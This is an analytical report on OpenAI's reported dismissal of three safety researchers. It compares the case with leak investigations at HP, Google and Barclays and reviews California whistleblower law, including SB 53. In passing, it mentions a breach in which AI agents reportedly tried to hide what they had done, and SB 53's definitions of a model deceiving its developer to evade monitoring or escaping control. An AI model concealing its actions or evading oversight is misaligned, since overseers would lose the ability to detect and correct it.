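The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. thezvi noted that OpenAI, in its reply of 9 October, did not claim to have told them what the further breach of trust was. Without a written charge, the researchers can't disprove the accusation, and OpenAI can change it. They wrote that they had heard rumours inside the company about a "shared board-level memo", which nobody had raised with them before the dismissals. They called this a mistaken assumption but did not say whose memo it was.

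OpenAI also has not described the information, even in broad terms. It could say whether the information concerned Astra's design, the Hugging Face breach or a personnel matter without revealing a secret. Knowing whether the information reached anyone outside the company would help too, because "mishandled" could mean that someone passed it to a competitor or discussed it on the wrong app.

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the three say conduct that had been normal a month earlier had become a reason for dismissal. OpenAI has not published the rules that applied in August and September, when Korbak and Balesni were talking to Greenblatt. Both sides could be partly right. A rule that employees must use approved apps can be clear even if managers have ignored it for years. The rules for sharing information with an outside investigator may have been unclear, because OpenAI had never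 been through such an inquiry before.

How OpenAI treated other employees who did the same would also matter. The company said on 9 October that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. This suggests that contact with outsiders was not enough for dismissal, but OpenAI has not said whether those researchers also used Signal. If dozens did and only three outspoken ones lost their jobs, the rule would look like an excuse. If OpenAI also dismissed people for this who had never criticised it, the three would have a weaker complaint. Only OpenAI can make this comparison, because it knows who else the security team questioned in September and what the team found on their phones.

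### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI was investigating a real leak of information about a valuable secret, and it questioned people who knew about the subject and were in contact with the outside researcher it suspected. It found that some of them had discussed company business with him on an unapproved app that deleted the messages. The company had given METR access on the condition that its intellectual property stayed protected, and Korbak had argued against strict limits on access. An unofficial channel would make such a condition worthless. OpenAI could lose trust in an employee for using one even if it never found out what the messages contained.

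The theory that OpenAI wanted to punish criticism also has weaknesses. Korbak had said publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and that he was free to say so. There are no reports that OpenAI dismissed any others of the 394 employees who signed the petition. The company also said it would keep working with outside evaluators, and in November it signed agreements with four, including METR. None of the three has claimed that a manager told them they were dismissed for their views, though Korbak and Balesni have said they believe they were. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says OpenAI told him outright that he was dismissed rather than reprimanded because he had been warned for sending a memo to the board.

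OpenAI may also have honest reasons for saying so little. Describing the leaked information exactly would show rivals which parts of The Information's story were right, after Pachocki had called the story confused. If the source still works at the company, details of the evidence would help them avoid being caught. A public accusation that OpenAI couldn't prove might lead to a defamation suit. The evidence may include what other employees told the investigators in confidence. A detailed accusation might also hurt the three more than a vague one when they look for work. thezvi, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepted that even an employer with good reasons would find it difficult to publish them.

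These reasons explain why OpenAI has told the public little, but they don't explain as well why it told Korbak, Balesni and Wang so little. It could have given each of them a written account in confidence, as they already had a duty to protect its secrets. Its lawyers may have advised against this because a written account could become evidence in a lawsuit, and an employer that can dismiss people without proving cause has little legal reason to take that risk.

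### The case for the researchers

The three were central to much of what had recently made OpenAI uncomfortable. Korbak was METR's contact in an inquiry that damaged the company's reputation, Balesni was seeking limits on designs that OpenAI might want to use, and Wang had named the movement to slow down AI development. OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour but reportedly gave them different reasons. It seems unlikely that an honest search for one leaker would have found serious misconduct by these three and, as far as anyone has reported, nobody else.

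The investigators didn't search everyone equally, so coincidence doesn't explain the dismissals. They looked at people who knew about the monitoring problem and talked to Greenblatt, and those people were likely to be outspoken about safety. A company that examines a small group closely will usually find some broken rules. Such a search would produce the same result even if nobody intended to punish critics, but speaking to outsiders about safety would still have made an employee more likely to lose their job.

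The three employees' openness also counts in their favor. Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal where the chief scientist would see it and raised his own with a board member. Korbak used the company's Slack as well as Signal. Wang says she reported herself. All three were asked to show their phones, and security staff were able to examine them. This doesn't prove that no secret got out, and people who have done something wrong sometimes cooperate too. But an employee who meant to harm OpenAI would probably not have told its leaders so much about whom they were talking to and why.

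The dismissed researchers' case is weakest on Signal. Korbak does not deny using it for work, and the deleted messages can't support his claim that he shared nothing confidential. His colleagues' loss of their jobs over it may lead other researchers to use approved apps, whatever they think of OpenAI's motives.

The public evidence therefore supports a modest version of OpenAI's case. Some of the three probably broke a rule about approved channels, and the company had a legitimate interest in that rule. Nothing made public shows that any of them passed on a secret or was behind The Information's story, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of being the source. Only OpenAI has the records that could show whether it would have dismissed less troublesome employees for the same conduct.

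### Fear among the staff

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand, comes from someone with a grievance, and is hard to check because frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly. thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI were not commenting on the case. They may be afraid, but they may also be respecting the confidentiality of a personnel matter or know more than outsiders do.

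Several former employees commented on the dismissals. Pamela Mishkin called them a clear effort to undermine the labs' promises about outside evaluators. Girish Sastry said OpenAI had a habit of offering vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Neither claimed to have seen the evidence, and both were judging the company by its past. METR, which works with OpenAI and has an interest in keeping its access, declined to comment to NPR.

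This fear does not depend on whether the dismissals were fair. Researchers who are unsure which conversations are allowed will tend to have fewer of them, and may stop answering an evaluator's questions about a problem the company itself wants to solve. OpenAI could reduce the damage without reopening the three cases by publishing its rules for working with outside groups, as the three had asked. thezvi called the quality of those rules a key early test of OpenAI's intentions.

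The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI continued that work, but in November the three said its new agreements gave much less access than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Balesni recalled watching auditors bargain over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. Balesni said he asked colleagues why this was necessary and nobody had a good answer. There is no evidence that the people who decided to dismiss him knew about these conversations.

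### Questions from Congress and the states

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). The members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

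The members also argued that OpenAI had ignored warnings from its own staff. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The members complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. The reports do not name the two employees, so the episode is weak evidence of why OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but it may help explain why members of Congress were reluctant to trust the company's account.

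The letter from twenty members does not oblige OpenAI to answer. OpenAI is not reported to have published a reply since the deadline, though it may have replied privately. None of the three researchers is reported to have sued. They may have decided against it, or they may be negotiating or still preparing a case.

State officials had raised the issue of retaliation before the dismissals. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, 2026), a press release about the Hugging Face breach, a group of attorneys general called on OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. In their letter of 4 August, which the office published, they also demanded internal records of concerns and complaints about safety. OpenAI therefore knew, when it dismissed the three, that several states were watching how it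 treated its critics. It must have been either confident of its evidence or willing to accept the resulting suspicion.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI's security staff were questioning two researchers who had worked on the company's own investigation of the breach and would be natural witnesses for the state. No one has publicly claimed that the two inquiries were connected.

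On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, blaming the attack on a culture that puts rapid growth ahead of safety. He also accused the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details of other incidents. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has found, and that it had been open about the breach. The suit concerns the breach, and a court can decide it without ruling on the dismissals. But if the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal messages about safety warnings and question former employees under oath, which was not possible through the researchers' letter or the one from Congress.

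The three had asked OpenAI's own oversight bodies to act first. News coverage of the dismissals does not mention a review by the Safety and Security Committee or the other two bodies that received their letter.

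## Leak hunts at HP, Google and Barclays that outside authorities examined

Nobody with the power to demand OpenAI's records has published findings about its dismissals, so outsiders can only compare the two sides' accounts. Three older inquiries at other companies are better documented, because outside authorities obtained internal documents and questioned some of the people involved. HP, the computer maker, hunted for a director who was talking to reporters. Google dismissed employees who had been organising their colleagues, and gave data security as its reason. The chief executive of Barclays, a British bank, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising him and a friend he had recruited.

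Only the Barclays case ended in official findings. HP and Google settled before any court decided whether they broke the law, so the e-mails and testimony from those two cases are stronger evidence than the accusations. Because all three leak hunts went badly enough to attract the authorities, they can't show how often leak investigations go wrong.

### HP's search for a boardroom leaker, 2005–2006

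HP had an ordinary reason to look for a leaker, since leaks from a listed company can move share prices and give some investors an unfair advantage. Patricia Dunn, who became HP's non-executive chair early in 2005, testified at a congressional hearing on 28 September 2006 that other directors had asked her to keep looking for whoever was telling reporters about the board's business (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal*, hearing transcript, 2006).

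The first inquiry ran from April to August 2005 and failed to find the source. New leaks about another listed company, CSC, followed in January 2006, and Dunn said they might have moved its share price by as much as 8%. She and HP's chief executive, Mark Hurd, agreed to try again. Dunn says she recommended an outside firm, but HP's general counsel, Ann Baskins, felt strongly that the job should go to Kevin Hunsaker, HP's chief ethics lawyer, who reported to Baskins. Hunsaker kept the team from the first inquiry, including the private investigator Ron DeLia.

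#### How the investigators got the phone records

DeLia's suppliers used "pretexting", which means lying about who you are to obtain someone's private records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) describes people calling the phone company and posing as the customer, or opening an online account in the customer's name. HP supplied personal details for this, including parts of people's Social Security numbers. The victims were current and former directors and employees, several journalists, and members of their families.

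People outside HP made these calls. DeLia ordered the records from a company called Action Research Group, which got them from smaller suppliers. The exhibits at the hearing included three pages listing calls that Dawn Kawamoto, a reporter at CNET News, made in January 2006. They also included records of the home phone and fax machine of George Keyworth, the director HP eventually identified as the source. Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing, said the team had also followed people, tried to put tracing software into a reporter's e-mail, and considered planting spies in newsrooms.

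Using so many intermediaries made it easier for senior people not to know what was going on. Dunn testified that she thought the phone records came from public sources. When Whitfield asked where the public could get such records, she said she did not know.

#### The warnings and the legal advice

On 30 January 2006 Anthony Gentilucci, a security manager, e-mailed Hunsaker that DeLia's investigators called phone operators "under some ruse". He thought this was "on the edge but above board". Hunsaker replied, "I shouldn't have asked." About a week later Vince Nye, who worked for Gentilucci, wrote to Gentilucci that the method was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal", and asked him to stop it. Fred Adler, an HP investigator who had spent 13 years as a state law enforcement officer, testified that he and a colleague also raised concerns with their managers. HP's lawyers assured them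 that everything was legal, and the team carried on.

Some HP staff did recognise the problem and report it, but their reports ended up with the lawyers running the inquiry. The same thing happened after the inquiry ended, when Tom Perkins, a director who had resigned from the board, asked HP's outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, whether the methods had been lawful. Sonsini, one of the best-known lawyers in Silicon Valley, had taken no part in the inquiry, so he put the question to Hunsaker and Baskins. He then told Perkins that the process was "well done and within legal limits", which was really Hunsaker's opinion of his own work.

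Whitfield said his staff had found only one formal legal opinion on pretexting. It came from DeLia's lawyer, and according to Whitfield a law clerk had written it. Dunn said there was another memo, which HP had not produced. Sonsini's firm later examined the matter itself and concluded that the methods might well have fallen under a California law against getting customer records from a phone company by deception.

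#### Who knew, and what HP paid

It is still unclear how much Dunn knew. DeLia told Sonsini's firm in August 2006 that he had "no doubt" he had discussed pretexting with her, including the impersonation. Baskins' notes of 15 June 2005 mention using "pretexting to extract the information", and list questions next to Dunn's initials. Dunn disputed DeLia's account. She said she didn't remember the meeting and first noticed the word "pretexting" in June 2006. She also said investigators had used deception to get her own phone records. DeLia, Baskins and Hunsaker could have helped settle this, but they refused to testify, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. They were among ten former executives and consultants who did so on the same day, according to Workforce's *Hurd Tells Congress HP Way Can Be Restored* (2006).

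HP had already admitted the pretexting in a 6 September filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dunn had planned to stay as chair until January but left immediately when criticism grew, and Hurd replaced her (JURIST, *HP braces for ‘pretexting’ hearing after board chair resigns*, 2006). Two other directors and at least three senior executives also lost their positions over the affair, according to *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal* (Gordon, 2006).

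In December 2006 HP paid $14.5 million to settle California's civil case. Datamation reported that $13.5 million of this went into a new state fund for enforcing privacy and intellectual property law, which left at most $1 million for penalties and costs. HP agreed to change its corporate governance, and the state agreed not to bring civil claims against HP's directors or staff. There was no finding of liability, and HP never had to answer the accusations in court because California filed its complaint and the settlement together.

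Two months earlier the state had charged Dunn and four others with felonies. A judge dismissed the charges against Dunn in March 2007, and none of the other state cases went to trial. Bryan Wagner, the supplier who sold the Keyworths' phone records, pleaded guilty to federal charges. Congress also explicitly made it a federal crime to obtain phone records by deception.

The inquiry had a legitimate purpose and apparently named the right man, but the way it identified him still led to criminal charges. Adler told the committee that HP's staff sign an agreement letting the company look at anything on its own network, including company phone records, but that investigators who want records from outside the network have to obtain them legally.

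### Google's dismissals under its data-security rules, 2019–2022

In late 2019 Google fired five employees who had taken part in protests or organised colleagues. Some had campaigned against the company working for US Customs and Border Protection. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency that protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions. In December 2020 the board's lawyers filed a formal complaint against Google on behalf of two of them, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers.

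Berland had looked at other employees' calendars. Spiers had added a pop-up message to the company's internal version of the Chrome browser that reminded colleagues of their right to organise. Google said at the time that it had dismissed someone who had "abused privileged access to modify an internal security tool", according to Engadget's *Labor agency alleges Google illegally fired two workers who tried to organize*. Google did not claim that Berland or Spiers had leaked anything to the press.

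Google had a reasonable argument, at least about Spiers. An employer has to trust engineers who can change a company-wide security tool not to use it for their own messages, even harmless ones. The NLRB's lawyers thought this was not the real reason. They accused Google of watching and questioning employees who were organising, and of dismissing the two to discourage the others.

Vice's *Here’s the NLRB Complaint Alleging Google Illegally Fired and Surveilled Workers* reported that the complaint also alleged that several of Google's policies violated labour law. GPA's *[US] Google cannot cloak ‘antiunion campaign’ documents* lists the calendar rule that Berland had broken among the disputed policies and says the board had found it unlawful. The board's lawyers had only alleged this, and no judge had ruled on it. If a judge had agreed with them, Google could not easily have relied on the rule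 to justify the dismissal.

#### The documents that Google wanted to keep secret

The hearing began in 2021, and the judge ordered Google's legal chief to testify. The case then stalled over documents from Project Vivian, Google's campaign between 2018 and 2020 to discourage employees from forming a union. In one document, Google's director of employment law described the project as an effort to convince employees "that unions suck". Google claimed legal privilege over the documents, which lets a company keep its lawyers' advice and some preparation for lawsuits secret. Computer Weekly (2022) reported that Judge Paul Bogas ordered the immediate release of about 180 documents in January 2022 and called Google's use of the privilege "to put it charitably, an overreach".

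That document shows what some of Google's lawyers thought of unions, but not why the company dismissed Berland or Spiers. Google said it had decided not to use its consultants' ideas. In a CNN report carried by KRDO, its spokesperson said the case was about employees "breaching clear security protocols" and had nothing to do with unions. The judge never reached the question of how Google treated other people who looked at calendars or changed internal tools without permission.

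The dispute over privilege matters for leak investigations generally, because lawyers often help run them. At HP, too, one of the memos Whitfield showed Dunn was marked as written "at the direction of counsel". HP let Sonsini answer the committee's questions about his advice, but a company that refuses to do the same can withhold much of the evidence about its motives until a judge orders its release.

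#### How the case ended

Google settled with Berland first, in an agreement the NLRB approved in July 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that Google had denied wrongdoing. In March 2022 the company settled with six more engineers (O'Brien, 2022, *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing*). Some other reports gave the number as four, probably because they left out two who had not been fired. By then the judge had ordered Google to produce more than 1,500 documents, according to Masmoudi (2022), a law student who covered the settlement for a labour blog.

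Neither side got a ruling on whether the dismissals were lawful. Google said it was pleased to avoid years of litigation and stood by its security policies. Spiers, who had wanted her job back, concluded that Google could dismiss anyone it liked if it was willing to fight in court, and that "there is no real recourse". Sophie Waldman, another of the dismissed engineers, told Vice that she wished they could have made Google change its policies directly.

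The NLRB's lawyers left Waldman and two other employees out of the original complaint and added them later. All three had objected to the company's work for the border agency. Their late inclusion suggests the lawyers at first doubted whether protesting about a customer counted as protesting about working conditions. Someone who objects to how a lab builds its models would face much the same question.

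### Margaret Mitchell and Google's AI ethics team

While the labour case was still under way, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led its ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation.

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her work account. Press reports said she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru. Google said its systems had found that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with several accounts outside the company. It dismissed Mitchell on 19 February, saying a review had confirmed that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential business documents and other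 employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and about what had happened to Gebru.

These versions of events don't contradict each other. Someone who gathers evidence of discrimination may also copy files they have no right to take, and a script collects far more than a person reading messages one at a time. Google has not said publicly what the business documents were about or who owned the outside accounts. It would matter a great deal whether the accounts belonged to a reporter, a lawyer or Mitchell herself.

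Software that detects bulk copying would flag both Mitchell and Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets, though nobody has suggested they had similar motives.

No court or regulator is publicly known to have ruled on Mitchell's dismissal, and only Google knows what its review examined, so her case is closer to OpenAI's than to the others here.

### Barclays and the anonymous letter, 2016–2018

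On 21 June 2016 a member of Barclays' board received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone who claimed to be a long-term shareholder. The writer criticised the recent hiring of a senior banker and the way Jes Staley, the chief executive, had dealt with concerns about the same man at a previous employer. A second letter, purportedly from Barclays employees, arrived three days later with similar complaints. Both letters were sent to people inside the bank, so neither was a leak in the ordinary sense. But Staley responded to the first much as a company responds to a leak, by asking the security staff to find out who was behind it.

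Two British regulators investigated Staley. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the safety of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises their conduct. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) gives the events in unusual detail:

- **28 June.** Staley asked the bank's security department to identify the author of the first letter.
- **29 June.** The heads of compliance, legal and human resources advised him not to try, because the letters might be whistleblowing. He accepted this, and the security staff stopped.
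- **8 July.** Compliance staff told him by phone that the complaints about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. They also said they would not try to identify the author in these circumstances.
- **11 July.** He told the security department that he had received clearance, and it resumed the search.
- **27 July.** Contacts in the US supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage on the first letter.
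- **3 August.** The security department told him that it could not get video footage of the purchase and had failed to identify the author.

The PRA found that Staley had misunderstood the phone call. He does not recall its details, but he took it to mean that compliance was no longer treating the letter as whistleblowing, and that he, as chief executive, could decide what to do. The PRA said he should have asked compliance for express confirmation and told them what he was planning. There was little written evidence of the conversation, and compliance staff recorded only that they had updated him and that no concerns remained.

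The bank's policy allowed it to unmask an anonymous whistleblower only when the allegations were both false and malicious. Staley believed that these were, but the policy left that decision to the bank's whistleblowing team, and he also believed that some of the older allegations about the banker were true. He was himself the subject of the complaint. The PRA's main criticism was that he had not recognised this conflict of interest and had let his own stake in the complaint "override his objectivity".

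Staley recognised that the same people might have sent both letters, but he thought they worked outside the bank. He did not try to trace the second letter because it seemed to come from employees, whom the policy protected. The PRA said he had overlooked a real risk that employees had written both, in which case tracing the first letter could have exposed them.

#### What New York added

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates the bank's New York branch, described plainer warnings. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) summarises its order. The head of the whistleblowing team told Staley that the letters were a whistleblowing matter and that none of the narrow exceptions applied, and came away believing that Staley had agreed to stop. Staley renewed the search three days later. The warning seems to have been given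 on the call of 8 July, so the two regulators gave rather different impressions of the same conversation. According to Hamblin's summary, Staley looked for the writers of both letters, while the PRA found that he had pursued only the writer of the first.

The New York regulator also explained how Barclays had obtained the postal information, while the PRA's notice mentions only "contacts in the US". An analyst at the bank told an inspector at the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail, that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity". Nobody told the inspector that the letter was about hiring an executive. As at HP, the search involved misleading an outside organisation to obtain records that the company could not get by asking honestly.

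According to Hamblin, Barclays had trained its staff every year on how to treat whistleblowers but had exempted its most senior managers and board members. The people with the most power to order a search for a whistleblower were therefore less likely than other staff to have learned why they shouldn't.

#### The fines and the limits of the findings

In May 2018 the two British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430. Each set its penalty at 10% of his relevant annual income, then reduced it by 30% because he settled early. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus. In December 2018 the New York regulator fined the bank $15 million.

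The FCA and PRA found that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but they did not find that he had acted without integrity, and they found that he had made no personal gain. The PRA expressly made no comment on whether the allegations about the banker were true, though Barclays' own whistleblowing team called them unsubstantiated. The bank never learned who the author was, so the regulators did not find that it had punished the author. They also did not have to decide whether the law protected the first letter. British rules extended the protection to people outside the firm only on 7 September 2016, about a month after the search ended.

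Staley was therefore fined for trying to identify the author. The PRA said that if he had succeeded, the damage to the bank's whistleblowing culture would have been high and might have deterred other whistleblowers. It also put his conduct at the less serious end of the scale, partly because he had stopped when his colleagues first told him to.

Both regulators were worried enough about Barclays' systems to require annual reports from the bank until the end of 2020. The reports had to include any complaints against senior managers and any attempt to unmask an anonymous whistleblower.

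### Who ordered the inquiries, and what exposed them

| | HP | Google | Barclays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | Dunn, with Hurd's agreement to the second inquiry | Not public | Staley |
| That person's stake | The leaks were disrupting the board she chaired | Unknown, though the company was campaigning against a union | The letter criticised him |
| What stopped it | Nothing, until it had named a director | Nothing, until Google had dismissed the five | Colleagues' advice, for 12 days; after that, lack of evidence |
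| What exposed it | A former director's complaints and HP's own filing | The dismissed employees' complaints to the NLRB | An employee's concerns, which reached the board in early 2017 |
| What outsiders decided | No finding of liability | No ruling on the dismissals | A breach of the duty of care by Staley; breaches of banking rules by the bank |

Staley had the most obvious stake, and his case shows that a conflicted leader can do damage without being dishonest. He thought the letters were a malicious attack on a colleague, and the regulators did not say he was lying about this. Executives in his position will usually feel that way about criticism, so their sincerity is no reason to let them run the search.

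Dunn's stake was smaller. She wasn't trying to silence a critic, as far as the public evidence shows, and investigators took her records along with everyone else's. HP's main problem was that the lawyers who ran the inquiry also told everyone else it was legal. Anybody's stake at Google is hard to judge because the public record doesn't name the people who chose to investigate and dismiss the five.

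As with Google, no published account identifies who opened OpenAI's investigations of 2024 and 2026 or who chose dismissal as the penalty. In the 2026 case, Korbak and his managers had disagreed about how much METR should see. If those managers also judged whether he had told METR's team too much, they had a conflict of interest, even if they were honest. If the decision was made by people who weren't part of that disagreement, OpenAI could say so without revealing any secrets.

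Security staff were a weak safeguard at both HP and Barclays. At HP, Adler and Nye objected, but their team continued once the lawyers had approved. At Barclays, the security department accepted Staley's word that he had clearance and did not check with the compliance staff who had told it to stop twelve days earlier.

These cases also took months or years to come to light or be settled. Barclays' directors learned of the search about six months after it ended, when, according to The District Sentinel, an employee raised concerns about how the bank handled whistleblowing. HP's board received the results of its inquiry in May 2006 and admitted the pretexting in September, after Perkins had complained. The engineers at Google waited more than two years for a settlement. On a similar timeline, any outcome for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would still be months or years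 away.

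## Which disclosures the law protects

Employment in California is normally at-will, but whistleblower laws forbid some reasons for a dismissal. Each law protects a disclosure only if its content, its recipient and the employee's belief all qualify, so someone who sends an accurate warning to the wrong person may have no protection. No lawsuit by Korbak, Balesni or Wang is publicly known. If one of them sued OpenAI, the court would not have to decide whether their warnings were correct or whether the company had treated them decently.

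### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code was in force when OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 and still is. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), it protects disclosures to government bodies, including the police, to the employee's superiors, and to any colleague empowered to look into the problem or put it right. The disclosure must concern a suspected violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. *Whistleblowers Are Protected* (2021), a notice from the state's Division of Labor Standards Enforcement, refers to employees who "have reason to believe" that their employer is breaking the law. Employees can be mistaken or have a selfish motive and still be protected.

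The law firm Work Lawyers calls the section unusually broad because many federal whistleblower laws cover only particular industries or kinds of misconduct. The California Supreme Court broadened it further in 2023 in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* A worker had complained to her employer about its own unlawful conduct, and a lower court ruled that this was not a disclosure because it revealed nothing new. The Supreme Court held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the violation. A researcher who tells managers about a legal violation that they have already discussed can therefore still be a whistleblower.

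Section 1102.5 has two limits that matter a great deal at an AI lab. It doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. It also makes an exception for trade secrets, so an employer can act against an employee who violates their confidentiality. It is unclear how far this exception reaches when the secret is itself evidence of lawbreaking.

### What SB 53 added

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The act protects some warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a law. The state legislature listed whistleblower protection and public information about AI risks among the law's purposes, as Bommasani and colleagues had recommended.

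#### Who is covered

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employer must be a frontier developer, meaning it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The definition of a critical safety incident therefore affects who can claim protection. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain thefts of model weights. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Korbak and Balesni's work seems to fall under this definition, since they studied monitoring and helped investigate the Hugging Face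 breach, in which the agents had tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may not cover an engineer who works on data centres or products, even if that engineer is the first to notice a danger. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still use section 1102.5 if they suspect a violation of the law, including SB 53.

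#### What they can report

A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

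- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage. The law also does not cover many concerns that employees might consider serious, such as bias, mental health or smaller accidents.

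The employee can also report that the developer has violated the law's transparency chapter. This may be more useful, because the chapter turns some of a company's promises into legal duties. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased weights. A developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An employee who has reasonable cause to think the company is ignoring its framework can therefore report a violation without proving that a disaster is likely.

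#### Whom they can tell

The law protects disclosures to the state attorney general and federal authorities. Within the company, it protects disclosures to anyone with authority over the employee, and to any other covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Directors probably have authority over employees, but the text does not mention them.

The list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators and California's Office of Emergency Services, although the law requires that office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who reported to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers disclosures to any government agency but only if the employee suspects a violation. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use, is the safer choice.

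#### The anonymous channel

A large developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, an easier standard than the reasonable cause required for protection against retaliation. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

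This would have made it harder for managers to keep a warning from the board. But an anonymous channel may not hide who wrote a report, especially where tenting limits knowledge of a model's design to a few people. The law requires the process to be reasonable but does not require an outside body to run it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law's protections but welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. A company can inform employees by displaying a notice in the workplace or by writing to each covered employee once a year.

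#### Contracts that silence employees

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from adopting or enforcing a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. It also forbids contracts that prevent disclosures protected by section 1102.5. The 2024 complaint to the SEC alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before speaking to federal authorities. Such a clause would now be hard to defend under state law as well as under the SEC's own rule.

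SB 53 would not have stopped everything that OpenAI's exit agreements did. An exit agreement could still forbid a researcher to criticise the company publicly, as long as it left them free to go to the attorney general. The law also doesn't mention former employees, so it is uncertain how much it helps someone who learns of a problem after leaving.

#### Proof and remedies

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show, by the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, that the protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report, for legitimate, independent reasons.

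The court can order the employer to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. It can also issue an injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding, the judge must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from using their rights. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote about such a "chilling" effect in their letter. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, but it can't stop the company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct.

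The fine of up to $1 million in SB 53 applies to breaches of the transparency chapter, not retaliation. Section 1102.5 has a penalty of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to Shouse Law. For a company of OpenAI's size, the risk of a court order to reinstate an employee or produce internal messages is probably a stronger deterrent.

### How a court decides why a company dismissed someone

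Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets the same two-step test for claims under section 1102.5. For years, some courts instead used a test that the US Supreme Court devised in 1973 for discrimination cases. Under that test, the employee sets out the basic facts of a claim, the employer gives a lawful reason for its action, and the employee must prove that the reason is a pretext.

The difference between the tests mattered in Lawson v. PPG (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for the paint maker PPG, reported through its ethics hotline that his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson had not proved that this reason was a pretext. The appeals court then asked the California Supreme Court which test applied, and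 it chose the one in section 1102.6. Under that test, an employee can win even if the employer's stated reason was true, as long as the report also contributed to the decision and the employer can't show that it would have made the same decision without the report.

Evidence of pretext still helps with both steps. Courts look closely at three kinds:

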